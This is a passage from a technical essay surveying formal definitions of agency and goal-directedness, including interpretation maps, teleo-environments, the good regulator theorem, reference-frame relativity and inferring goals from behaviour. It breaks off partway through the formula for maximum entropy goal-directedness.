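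The condition doesn't involve the machine's real surroundings. Someone could connect the coin machine to a traffic light, and its states would still represent consistent beliefs about a coin, though false ones. Virgo and colleagues intended this, because a reasoner can be consistent and wrong. They contrast their approach with Friston's free energy principle, which derives a system's beliefs from the statistics of its actual environment.

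The machine's workings strictly limit which interpretations are consistent. When there are finitely many states and inputs, consistency depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. If every input can take the machine from any state to any state, the only consistent interpretations are trivial ones in which all states carry the same belief. This is because, when an interpretation assigns a state a belief that gives an input positive probability, Bayes' rule determines exactly one new belief after that input. Since any state could come next, every state must carry that belief. A fault that could send the three-state machine to any state, even with a probability of one in a billion, would therefore rule out interpreting its states as beliefs about the coin.

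### Adding a goal

A reasoner that only updates its beliefs isn't yet an agent, so Biehl and Virgo add goals and actions using a standard kind of decision problem, the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). A POMDP consists of hidden states $h$, actions $a$, inputs $s$, a rule $\kappa(h',s\mid h,a)$ for how the world responds to an action, and a reward $r(h,a)$. The decision-maker never sees the hidden state, so they can only form a belief $b$ about it and update that belief after every action and input.

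Solving the problem means finding the best action for each belief. The value of a belief is the highest expected discounted reward that anyone who holds it can achieve:

$$V^*(b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_h b(h)\,r(h,a)+\gamma\sum_s P(s\mid b,a)\,V^*(b_{a,s})\Big].$$

Here $b_{a,s}$ is the updated belief, and the optimal policy $\pi^*(b)$ picks an action that achieves the maximum. Biehl and Virgo then consider a machine whose output $\omega(m)$ depends only on its internal state. An observer can interpret the machine as solving the problem if its beliefs update consistently and, for every state,

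$$\omega(m)=\pi^*(\psi(m)).$$

The machine always does what would be best if it held the belief attributed to it. Biehl and Virgo propose using "agent" for the machine together with the decision problem. The rewards are part of the interpretation, and the machine never receives them.

Suppose the three-state coin machine outputs "pass" when undecided and otherwise bets on the side it has seen. A correct bet earns 1, a wrong one loses 2 and a pass earns nothing. At even odds a bet loses 0.5 on average, so the best policy is to pass until the coin is known and then bet on the right side, as the machine does. The machine also solves a perverse problem, in which the observer assumes that the display shows the opposite of the true result and that the machine wants to lose its bets. Under this interpretation, after "heads" the machine believes that the coin is double-tailed and bets on heads in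 order to be wrong. Every step is consistent and optimal under both interpretations.

Biehl and Virgo's example is a problem that Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its belief that the hidden state is 1, and its output switches when that number reaches 0.1188. The beliefs update correctly, but the printed rewards don't fit the outputs. A machine that starts out certain that the hidden state is 1 would get more reward at any discount factor by always giving output 1, so something is probably mislabelled. The definition doesn't depend on this example, because for any such problem with a known solution, someone can build a machine whose states are the beliefs and whose outputs are the optimal actions.

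### A machine with one state

The smallest possible case is a machine with one internal state that always gives the same output. A doorstop is an example, if its possible outputs are "stay" and "move" and it always gives "stay". Let the hidden world also have one state, and let the reward be 1 for staying and 0 for moving.

The doorstop's belief gives probability 1 to the only hidden state, and no input could change that, so the interpretation is consistent. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while moving once and then staying is worth 9. The optimal action is to stay, which is what the doorstop does. Under Biehl and Virgo's definition, the doorstop and this problem together are an agent.

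An observer can interpret even a one-state machine as having a belief about the coin. The machine can't be interpreted as undecided, because after one toss it would have to become certain and it has no second state to represent that. But suppose it always outputs "bet on heads", and the observer interprets its only state as certainty that the coin is double-headed. Heads confirms the belief, and tails is subjectively impossible, so the condition places no constraint on what happens after tails. The interpretation would remain consistent even if the coin landed tails a thousand times in a row.

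A similar construction works for any deterministic machine with finitely many states and inputs. We can take the hidden world to be an exact copy of the machine that receives the same inputs, and interpret the machine as always knowing the copy's state. We can also define the reward so that the machine earns it by giving the output the copy would give. The machine's beliefs are then always correct and its outputs are optimal.

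The definition excludes some machines, but not the ones most people would want it to exclude. Suppose a thermostat has two states, "heating" and "not heating", and whatever the temperature reading, it has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending up in the wrong state. Every transition is possible, so both states must carry the same belief. That belief has only one optimal action under $\pi^*$, but the thermostat has two outputs, so no interpretation works, even though one can for a perfect thermostat. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that they require exact Bayesian updating and leave approximate versions aside. This requirement seems too strict for any physical device.

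### Which behaviours a goal can explain

McGregor and colleagues avoid this difficulty by returning to outward behaviour. They assume that a theorist knows a system's whole policy, and they ignore its internal states. They pair the policy with a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment that responds to the system's outputs and at each step may also produce a "success" signal that the system cannot see. The supposed goal is for success to occur at least once. If no other policy has a higher chance of achieving this, the theorist may attribute to the system the beliefs and the goal that the teleo-environment represents.

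Every system admits such an interpretation, because in an environment where success never happens, all policies have zero chance of success and so all are optimal, as with the all-zero reward function. A stricter requirement is that a policy be *uniquely* optimal for some teleo-environment, so that knowing the goal and beliefs would be enough to work out exactly what the system does. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that exactly the deterministic policies meet this requirement.

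To show that every deterministic policy qualifies, they construct an environment that tests for it. At each step, the environment sends a random input and gives a 3/4 chance of success, as long as the system has done exactly what the policy would do. After one departure, success is impossible. The chance that the chosen policy has not succeeded after $n$ steps is $(1/4)^n$, which shrinks to zero, so the policy is certain to succeed eventually. Any other policy has some chance of departing before its first success, and so of never succeeding. A policy whose first output always differs from the chosen policy's succeeds only 75 per cent of the time.

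The converse holds because a random policy is a weighted average of other policies, and its chance of success is the same weighted average of theirs. At least one of those policies must be at least as likely to succeed, so the random policy can't be the only optimal one. For example, someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability might be playing optimally, but no teleo-environment makes that the only optimal way to play.

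McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour, and they name Orseau and colleagues' approach as one that must overcome it. Orseau and colleagues can answer that their weights make contrived goals improbable from the start. The testing environment is an extremely contrived goal, since it amounts to a belief that one must do exactly what one does or lose all hope of success. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such a belief would rarely if ever help to explain a real agent. They also concede that their framework cannot rank interpretations, so it does not capture Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others.

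### Updating as if the goal were still unmet

The framework does constrain how attributed beliefs change over time. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on its first step and entering environment X. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y. It can't tell X and Y apart, and any later success requires action A in X and action B in Y.

An optimal system acts as if it were certainly in Y, even though ordinary Bayesian reasoning gives X a probability of 90 per cent, which seems to favour A. In X the system has already achieved its goal, so taking A leaves its chance of at least one success at 90 per cent, whereas taking B raises it to 100 per cent.

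The general result is that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then what remains of the policy after some inputs and outputs is optimal for an updated teleo-environment. The update conditions on those inputs and outputs and on success not having happened yet, even if it has. McGregor and colleagues call this update *value-laden filtering*. The proof resembles the standard argument for Bellman's equation. If another continuation had a better chance of success from that point on, switching to it would improve the overall chance of success, so the original policy would not have been optimal.

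A theorist who prefers ordinary Bayesian updating can use it by attributing to the system a slightly different environment, in which success can happen only once. Every policy has the same chance of success in this environment as in the original. The theorist can therefore choose between two accounts of how the system's beliefs change without changing any prediction about what it will do.

Both results assume that the system could have followed the alternative policy, but that policy may require more memory than the system has. McGregor and colleagues adapt the problem of the absent-minded driver from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997). A driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether he has passed any. If he turns off at each exit with probability $p$, he succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, which is highest, at 1/4, when $p$ is one half. This is the only optimal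 policy for a driver with no memory. Once he has passed the first exit, however, his chance of success is one half, and he would do better to turn off with a higher probability. A theorist who attributed the original problem to him and updated it after he passed the first exit would no longer find him optimal, even among drivers with no memory.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a paper whose title claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Their theorem covered only regulators that were not unnecessarily complex. Researchers have also built many simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model inside. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version that holds for every good regulator, but it uses a different definition of having a model.

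They consider a deterministic system with internal state $x$ and an environment in state $y$. An observer chooses a *good set* $G$ of pairs $(x,y)$, which may describe a suitable room temperature or a suitable body temperature. The system is a *good regulator* if there is a non-empty set $R$ inside $G$ that the two together never leave once they are in it. Beliefs are now sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. In state $x$, the system supposedly believes that the environment is in one of the states

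$$\psi(x)=\{y : (x,y)\in R\},$$

and its goal is for the environment to be in one of the states that $G$ pairs with $x$.

The belief map is consistent if, after each action and input, the new belief includes every state that is still possible given the old belief and the new evidence. It may include others too, since Virgo and colleagues allow the system to forget. They prove that a system is a good regulator, with sets $G$ and $R$, exactly when these beliefs are consistent, at least one internal state has a non-empty belief, and the system always believes that its goal is met. The proof matches each condition with a requirement on $R$. The system and its environment never leave $R$ exactly when the beliefs update consistently, $R$ is non-empty exactly when some belief is, and $R$ lies inside $G$ exactly when every belief implies that the goal is met.

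A thermostat shows how much depends on $R$. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat then reads the new temperature and turns the heater on at 20 °C or below and off at 21 °C or above. The observer counts 18 to 22 °C as good.

| Choice of $R$ | Belief when on | Belief when off |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | Exactly 20 °C | Exactly 21 °C |
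| Largest | 18 to 21 °C | 19 to 22 °C |

Both rows satisfy the theorem. Under the first interpretation, the thermostat always knows the exact temperature. Under the second, it measures the temperature exactly and then forgets most of what it measured. The device and the good set are the same in both, so the interpretations differ only in the observer's choice of $R$.

The doorstop is a good regulator too, if it keeps doors open. It has only one state, so its belief is always the whole of $R$. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and use it to account for the simple robots. A detective who eliminates suspects one at a time is at the other extreme, because the detective's belief about the case would change as their internal state changed. Virgo and colleagues expect most interesting systems to fall in between, but they don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is. They also reject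 Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that engineers should always begin by building a model.

Virgo and colleagues make the observer's role explicit. They write in the abstract that models "are imposed on [the system] from outside", and add later that another observer might attribute different beliefs and norms to the same system. But they don't think every interpretation is acceptable. The patterns in a system's dynamics that make an interpretation possible are real, and anyone who knows the dynamics can check whether a proposed interpretation is consistent.

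*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates the theorem and applies it to observers within a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two points. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Polani (2026), also use POMDPs to describe agents in *Active Inference*, but they build the beliefs and preferences into the agent from the start. They measure its agency by its *empowerment*, the amount of information its actions can convey to its own later observations. This approach suits systems designed with explicit beliefs and preferences, whereas interpretation maps are meant for systems whose states are unlabelled.

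Virgo and colleagues list three choices an observer must make: which system to treat as the agent and where its boundary lies, what it is trying to do, and how it is achieving that. They also suggest several ways to remove the observer. A mathematician could study every possible combination of choices at once, or rank the combinations by a numerical score. A biologist might instead argue that survival is more fundamental than any other goal, and define the good set as all the states in which the system still exists.

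## Abel and colleagues: every condition for agency needs a reference frame

All the definitions so far leave something for an observer to choose. Abel and colleagues, who study reinforcement learning, argue that no definition can avoid this. They take a well-known list of conditions for agency, rather than proposing a new test, and argue that nobody can check any of the conditions without first choosing a reference frame.

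### The list of conditions

The list comes from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), a paper on cognitive science and robotics. The paper sets three conditions for agency: the system is an individual distinct from its environment, it is the active source of its interaction with that environment, and it has a goal or norm that it can meet or fail to meet.

Their examples include systems that fail just one of these conditions. A kitten being warmed by its mother is an individual, and staying warm is a norm for it, but the action comes from the mother. A Parkinson's tremor starts in the patient's own body but serves no norm. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three.

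Abel and colleagues split the last condition in two, so that an agent must have a goal and must also adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They also weaken the original requirements. Barandiaran and colleagues require a system to define its own individuality and generate its own norms, whereas Abel and colleagues require only that it have a boundary and a goal. A thermostat can meet the newer conditions, but it fails the original ones because a householder sets its temperature and a factory assembled its parts.

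### What an observer has to choose for each condition

**The boundary.** Besides Bohr's stick, Abel and colleagues rely on Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019). Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before using it, and a programmer can count the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game. Suppose a game shows two screens equally often, and they differ by one pixel. Moving left scores a point on the first screen and moving right scores one on the second, but shrinking the image erases that pixel. If the shrinking is part of the game, no policy can average more than half a point, whereas the best policy scores every time if the shrinking is part of the program.

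A program that always moves left behaves the same and averages half a point under either boundary, but it is optimal under one and far from optimal under the other. Jiang makes the general point that the best policy can depend on the boundary, although a fixed policy's expected score does not. The boundary therefore matters to any definition that depends on whether a system acts optimally for a given goal, as Biehl and Virgo's does.

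One could object that an observer who moves the boundary is just asking about a different object. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary may be a special case, but say their argument doesn't rest on it alone.

One of Abel and colleagues' conditions for agency is that a system be the source of its own action. A wall knocked over by a wrecking ball moves with energy from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird flapping its wings moves itself. To show that this distinction depends on a reference frame, Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues' remark that their own results depend on the variables in the model.

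*Defining Agency* contains better support. Its authors reject energy as the criterion, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. They also doubt that statistics could separate a diver from someone falling off a cliff, since the two differ physically for only a split second. They propose that an agent changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\in Q.$$

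Here $S$ is the state of the system and $E$ is the state of the environment. $Q$ is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other, and $p$ is the subset that the system changes during a period $T$. The diver's leg muscles, for instance, replace standing on rock with free fall. But Barandiaran and colleagues admit that whether something counts as a changed condition or as an ordinary influence between variables is "often a matter of choice for the modeler". If a modeller treats the heater as a condition on how the room warms and cools, the thermostat changes that condition and is the active party. If the heater is one more variable in $E$, the thermostat and the room only influence each other.

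Anyone can attribute a goal to anything, as Dennett's lectern example shows. An observer can exclude contrived goals with a principle such as simplicity or usefulness, but Abel and colleagues regard that principle as one more arbitrary choice.

**Adaptation.** A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its rule stays the same, so whether it adapts depends on which changes count. Abel and colleagues support this with a theorem from Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. There, a *basis* is any set of policies, and a learning rule $\sigma$ picks one of them after each history $h$. The basis *generates* a policy $\lambda$ if some learning rule reproduces it:

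$$\lambda(h)=\sigma(h)(h)\quad\text{for every history } h \text{ that can occur.}$$

By the theorem, every policy in every environment has infinitely many bases that generate it without containing it. An observer can therefore describe any system as switching between policies. The thermostat switches whenever the room crosses 20 °C if the basis consists of "always heat" and "never heat", but it need never switch if the basis contains its own rule.

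The theorem applies too broadly to be a good account of adaptation. A broken thermostat that always heats can be described using a basis of two policies, one that heats only on odd-numbered steps and one that heats only on even-numbered steps. Alternating between them produces constant heating, so relative to this basis the thermostat switches policies at every step, even though it ignores every temperature reading.

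### One thermostat in two frames

Abel and colleagues illustrate their claim with a thermostat but don't work out the frames in detail. The table shows one way to do so.

| Choice | First frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Sensor and switch | Sensor and switch |
| Source of action | Heater is a condition the switch changes | Heater is a condition the switch changes |
| A goal counts if it | predicts outputs better than chance | predicts outputs better than a mechanical rule |
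| Adaptation is | any change of output in response to an input | a change from "heat below 20 °C" to another rule |
| Verdict | Agent | Not an agent |

In the first frame, the goal of keeping the room near 20 °C predicts every output, and the outputs change with the readings. In the second frame, the rule "heat below 20 °C" predicts the outputs just as well as the goal does, and the thermostat follows that rule all year. Either fact would be enough to disqualify it as an agent in that frame. Yet the two observers agree about everything the thermostat does and would do.

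The verdict could reverse again if the second observer moved the boundary to include the householder, who turns the dial down after a large gas bill. That larger system does change its heating rule, and a goal such as saving money may well predict its behaviour better than any simple rule.

### From relative conditions to relative agency

Given a boundary, a system is an agent if it meets the other three conditions. Each condition depends on a reference frame, so Abel and colleagues conclude that agency does too.

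Even if each condition for agency depends on the reference frame, agency itself might not, because a combination of relative conditions can have the same answer in every frame. Whether a tree is to the left or right of a house depends on where we stand, but wherever we stand, it is never on both sides at once. To show that a system's agency is relative, one needs a frame in which the system meets all the conditions and another in which it fails at least one. The thermostat example provides both frames.

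Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on a reference frame for every system, but their supporting claims are weaker. They argue that the boundary and the goal depend on the frame for "nearly all" agents or systems, that adaptation does for "many" systems, and that the source of action does in at least some cases. These claims are enough to show that the agency of borderline systems depends on the frame. They don't settle whether any plausible frame would make a stone an agent or a healthy dog a mere mechanism.

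The two observers may also just mean different things by "agent", as two people can agree on a hill's height but disagree about whether it is a mountain. Abel and colleagues expect frames to remain necessary however people define the word. That is convincing for the boundary and the variables, since people who agree on every definition must still decide what to include, but it is less convincing for adaptation. Once the observers have agreed on a list of rules and decided that only a switch from one rule to another counts as adaptation, they have no choices left to make about whether the thermostat adapts.

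### Whether the choice is arbitrary

Even when an observer has to make a choice, that choice can be good or bad. Virgo and colleagues note that the goal an observer attributes to a robot may come from its designer's specification, and the goal attributed to an organism may stand in for a hypothesis about its evolution. An observer can misread the specification or get the evolutionary history wrong.

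Jiang gives an example in which one boundary is better than another by a standard that everyone involved accepts. A game has only one possible move, which earns 1 point on one screen and 0 on the other, and a program predicts half a point every time. The prediction is always wrong by half a point if the program receives the screens separately, but exactly right on average if they arrive already merged. The program earns half a point per round in both cases. A standard theorem guarantees at least 0.5 when the screens arrive merged but only −0.5 when they arrive separately, which is useless in a game without negative scores. Jiang then proves a different theorem that guarantees 0.5 under both boundaries. So a theorist can sometimes pick the better frame or restate the question so that the frame no longer matters.

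Abel and colleagues suggest turning Dennett's view into a principle for choosing the reference frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. They find it unclear which principles are defensible and leave the comparison to future research. If people generally agreed on one principle, the choice of frame would no longer be arbitrary in practice, although the system alone still wouldn't determine it.

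But people may want different things from a frame, and one that is useful to a company may be a bad one for a court. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue from social science that whether something has agency can vary with the observer and the legal context. They point out that companies may gain from persuading the public that AI models are agents, because blame can then fall on the model instead of its developers.

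Once the frame is fixed, whether something is an agent depends on the system. In the first frame above, for example, a working thermostat passes but one with a jammed switch fails. The forum post *a phylogeny of agents* therefore takes the argument too far when it applies it to ant colonies and reports that whether something is an agent depends "entirely" on the frame. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. This objection describes an unwelcome consequence of the argument but doesn't identify a false premise.

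### Systems that set their own frame

The strongest challenge comes from Barandiaran and colleagues, whose paper supplied the conditions. They argue that if an agent's boundary depended on an observer, that observer would be another agent, whose own boundary would need a further observer, and so on without end. They conclude that an agent has to distinguish itself from its surroundings.

There is a simpler way to avoid the regress, because a boundary can exist without anyone to draw it. If a cell is an agent relative to its membrane, that was true before there were biologists. The positive proposal is still a serious alternative to frames. It defines an individual as a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The system's norms are whatever it must do to keep the network going. A cell's chemistry and membrane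 maintain each other in this way, but a thermostat's sensor and switch do not. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) likewise requires the system to determine its own goals or norms. It adds that the intentional stance can predict behaviour without revealing the mechanism that causes it.

Barandiaran and colleagues say their test for what counts as an individual is objective, but they leave several cases open, including tools and features of the environment that an agent maintains. A beaver's dam decays without the beaver, and the beaver depends on the pond behind it, so the dam might qualify as part of the beaver. Somebody also has to list the processes and decide how much support counts as dependence. Barandiaran and colleagues say their definition would ideally pick out agents almost automatically from a model with unlabelled variables, but can't yet do so.

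*A Matter of Time* (2026) presents a related theory of biological agency that makes one of these choices, the timescale, explicit. According to the theory, the constraints that maintain an organism decay and regenerate on characteristic timescales. An observer still has to state a timescale, but can then test claims about what the organism does on that timescale.

### A formal follow-up

Abel and colleagues call their argument "purely philosophical" and leave a proof and a mathematical definition of frames to later work. Three months later, the same sixteen researchers published a formal paper on a closely related subject, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025). That paper doesn't define frames, but its measures show how the mathematics might include a frame.

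*Plasticity* is the influence of a system's inputs on its outputs, and empowerment, which Wilson and colleagues also use, runs the other way. If each output $A_i$ comes just before the input $O_i$, then for one system in one environment over $n$ steps they are

$$\mathfrak P=\sum_{i=2}^{n}\mathrm{MI}(O_{1:i-1};A_i\mid A_{1:i-1}),\qquad \mathfrak E=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{MI}(A_{1:i};O_i\mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

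Each term in the first sum is the number of bits that the inputs so far reveal about the next output, beyond what the earlier outputs reveal. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero.

Suppose a thermostat heats after a reading of "cold" and switches off after "warm". Nine times in ten, heating makes the next reading warm and switching off makes it cold. Someone who knows only the past commands has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next one. The readings remove that uncertainty, so the thermostat's plasticity is 0.47 bits per step after the first. Its empowerment is zero because its commands follow from its readings and give no further information to someone who already knows the readings. Every deterministic system, including a deterministic chess program, has zero empowerment for the same reason.

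The general definition of empowerment avoids this result by taking the maximum over a set of possible controllers. If the set includes every controller that could operate this heater, the maximum is 0.53 bits per step and the thermostat qualifies as an agent. The set of controllers is therefore part of the reference frame, and changing it can reverse the verdict. However, the broken thermostat is never an agent by this test, because the paper proves that a system that always gives the same output has zero plasticity for every set of environments.

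The test has no condition about goals, and it treats a system and its environment symmetrically. The thermostat's plasticity is the room's empowerment, and the thermostat's empowerment is the room's plasticity. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with two poker players, each of whom is the other's environment. But applied to one thermostat in one room, the test counts the room as an agent exactly when it counts the thermostat as one.

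## Whether behaviour alone can show agency

Two people who agree on a frame must still find out whether a system is an agent in that frame, often from its behaviour alone. Orseau and colleagues calculate an answer from a record of the system's inputs and outputs. Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. If a system has only a few possible behaviours, any description of them is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it. And because the record covers only what the system did, a system that serves a goal by accident looks the same as one that pursues it.

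### A mouse with two choices

The first objection applies to a mouse that can only go left or right. Neither group worked through such a case, but doing so is easy with the formulas of Orseau and colleagues.

Suppose the cheese is always on the right, and the mouse goes right $n$ times out of $n$. The observer considers two opposite goals, reaching the right-hand square and reaching the left-hand one, with an unknown error rate for each. Both goals give the record a probability of $1/(n+1)$, because the formula gives constant failure the same probability as constant success. The agent mixture is therefore also $1/(n+1)$. A device needs only one entry, for which way to go, and averaging over its possible values gives $1/(n+1)$ again. The observer's probability that the mouse is an agent therefore stays at its initial value of one half, however large $n$ is.

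Kenton and colleagues are right about this mouse, but the trouble comes from its unchanging situation as much as from its having only two options. Now let the cheese alternate between left and right in full view, with $n$ trials each, and let the mouse always follow it. As with the robot and the lamp, the goal still has one unknown, while a device now has one for each place:

$$M_d=\frac{1}{(n+1)^2},\qquad M_g=\frac{1}{2n+1},\qquad \frac{M_g}{M_d}=\frac{(n+1)^2}{2n+1}.$$

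With ten trials in each place, the odds are 121 to 21 that the mouse is an agent, a probability of about 0.85. If it makes one mistake in each place, the probability falls to about 0.75.

Adding new situations helps much more than repeating old ones. The table shows the results when the observer divides 20 trials equally among situations the mouse can tell apart and the mouse goes to the cheese every time.

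| Situations | Trials in each | Odds for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5.8 to 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 62 to 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,800 to 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 50,000 to 1 |

Some of this growth is spurious. An experimenter could turn two situations into four just by changing the colour of the light, which has nothing to do with the cheese. The observer's devices would then have to learn separately what the mouse does in red light and in blue light, and that would count against them.

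An observer may think of a device that follows the rule "go towards the smell of cheese", which also ignores the light. If that rule has a share $w$ of the devices' total weight and the same unknown error rate, the odds for an agent can never exceed $1/w$. The probability of an agent never rises above two thirds if the share is one half, but it can reach 99 per cent if the share is one in a hundred. Once the trials are varied enough, the result depends mainly on how much weight the observer initially gave the best mechanical rule.

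### The rock in the pipe

Kenton and colleagues warn that a method based only on the record may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. It would not do so on the simplest record, which is $n$ steps of staying. If the rock's possible outputs are "stay" and "move", both mixtures give this record a probability of $1/(n+1)$, so the observer remains undecided.

The mistake appears when the surroundings vary in ways that don't matter. Suppose the water runs fast on ten days and slowly on ten others, and the observer's devices have a separate entry for each speed. Staying put is the best way to stop the water on all twenty days, so the odds are again 121 to 21 for an agent, though nothing the rock did justifies them. Including the rule "always stay" among the devices, with a reasonable weight, corrects this. A prior that favours short descriptions would give the rule a very high weight. If the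 rule takes 2 bits to state and the goal of stopping the water takes 10, the odds are 256 to 1 that the rock is a device.

That answer is right, but it does not depend on what the rock would do in a wider pipe. Judging by simplicity gives the wrong answer when an accidental fit is complicated. For example, a warped plank in a stream might bend differently at each of twenty water levels, and each bend might happen to keep the pond behind it at a constant depth. A mechanical description needs a long table, while "it keeps the pond at a constant depth" takes one line, so the observer concludes that the plank is an agent. But if someone widened the stream, the plank would bend as before and the depth would start to vary.

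A defender of Orseau and colleagues can reply that nobody will ever find such a plank. If each bend had an even chance of being right, all twenty would be right about one time in a million. Accidents like the rock are believable because only one fact has to fit the goal. When a system suits a goal in many independent situations, accident is a poor explanation, although somebody may have carved the plank to behave that way.

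Kenton and colleagues also judge a system by its behaviour, but only after changing what its actions achieve and giving it time to learn. An observer can sometimes get the same information by waiting for such a change to happen on its own. If rust widens the pipe and water gets past the rock, the observer learns as much as an experimenter who widened the pipe with a drill. But the pipe may never rust, and a mouse that needs a hundred rounds to learn won't show that it can adapt if the cheese moves for only ten.

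Waiting can also mislead when a hidden cause affects both the system and its surroundings. Suppose floods widen the pipe and wash in bigger stones. An observer who records only the width of the pipe and the size of the stone in it will see the blockage adjust to every change, as if something were trying to keep the water back. Someone who widened the pipe by hand would see no adjustment. Zarncke's program works entirely from recorded data, so it has the same weakness when the data omit a common cause.

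### Letting the observer choose the situations

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much an observer gains by choosing the environments in which a system acts. They separate two reasons why behaviour fails to reveal a reward function. The first is that different reward functions can represent the same preferences. If $R$ gives the reward for each state, then $R$ and $\alpha R + c$, with $\alpha$ positive, lead to the same choices in every environment. The second is that an environment may not offer the choice that would distinguish two goals. Observing the system in a different environment can solve this second problem, but observing it for longer in the same one can't.

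In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps a second square, $y$, carries a smaller reward that the agent collects when $y$ lies on the way. The observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to $y$ instead when $x$ is 11 steps away and $y$ only 4, then $y$ is rewarding, and the observer also learns something about how the two rewards compare.

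Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere needs few experiments to estimate an agent's rewards. The experimenter first offers the agent pairs of states and lets it either stay where it is or move to the other. One experiment can test half of the states against the other half, so with 100 states, seven experiments are enough to find the best one and seven more to find the worst. In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. The experimenter makes the next gamble more attractive if the agent prefers to stay and less attractive if it prefers to gamble. Seven rounds of this, run for all the states at once, fix each reward to within a hundredth of the distance between worst and best, bringing the total to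 about 21 experiments.

Amin and Singh designed the procedure for systems already known to be agents, but it can also be applied to the rock. A rock stays in whatever state it is in, which the procedure treats as a choice. Staying in $s$ when it could have moved to $s'$ implies that $s$ is at least as good as $s'$, and staying in $s'$ implies the reverse, so all the states must be equally good and the reward function must be constant. No experiment can rule out a constant reward, but when every other reward function has been ruled out, the observer has strong evidence that the system has no preferences among these states.

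Real experimenters have less power. In one simulation on a 10 by 10 grid, the experimenter could only build walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 each, and the rest were worth nothing. Even for the best single-maze method, the largest error in estimating any square's reward averaged more than 5 points. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the idea for an observer who can choose an expert's next environment but cannot ask what the expert would do in a particular state.

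These methods assume that the system understands each new environment and acts optimally in it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can infer about a system's behaviour in an untested situation. They assume that the system is an agent that maximises a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the observed situations. Even with these assumptions, the observations often aren't enough to predict what the system would do in a new situation.

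In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. The observer wants to know which one the system would choose if every patient also took a drug that fixed their blood pressure at a certain level. In the recorded data, 40 per cent of patients already have that blood pressure. A works for half of these patients and B for all of them, so B looks better.

But the record doesn't show how the other 60 per cent would respond at that blood pressure, since they may differ in other ways. If all of them would respond to A and none to B, the success rates would be 80 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. If all of them would respond to B and none to A, the rates would be 20 per cent for A and 100 per cent for B. A system with the first belief would choose A and one with the second would choose B, although they have behaved identically so far.

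The observer can rule out A only if B's advantage among the patients on record is larger than any advantage A could have among the others. Here B helps an extra 20 per cent of all patients, but the treatments' effects on another 60 per cent are unknown. If the treatments' success rates at that blood pressure were the same but more than two thirds of patients already had it, the observer could be certain that the system would choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that such limits are exact, and that records from several environments make them tighter. But if the observer knows only that something will change, and not how, they cannot rule out any action.

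They also consider a system that has learned to pursue something merely correlated with the utility on record. Without an assumption about how strong the correlation is, the record again provides no information about what the system will do in a new situation.

This supports the general point behind the second objection. If a passive record often can't show what a known agent with a known utility would do in new circumstances, it will show no more about an unfamiliar object. Varied records narrow the possibilities, but the cases furthest from anything the observer has seen remain open.

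### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues take a position between the two. Like Orseau and colleagues, they measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, but they place the system in a causal model, as Kenton and colleagues do. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a system with policy $\pi$ that makes a series of decisions, each among $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, it is

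$$\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t\left(\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\right)\right].$$

The first logarithm measures how well a model agent with utility function $u$ and competence $\beta$ predicts each action, and the second how well a random guess does. As with a single decision, the model agent's probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$ rises with the action's value. It is proportional to $e^{\beta Q_\beta(s,a)}$, where the value $Q_\beta$ now includes later consequences:

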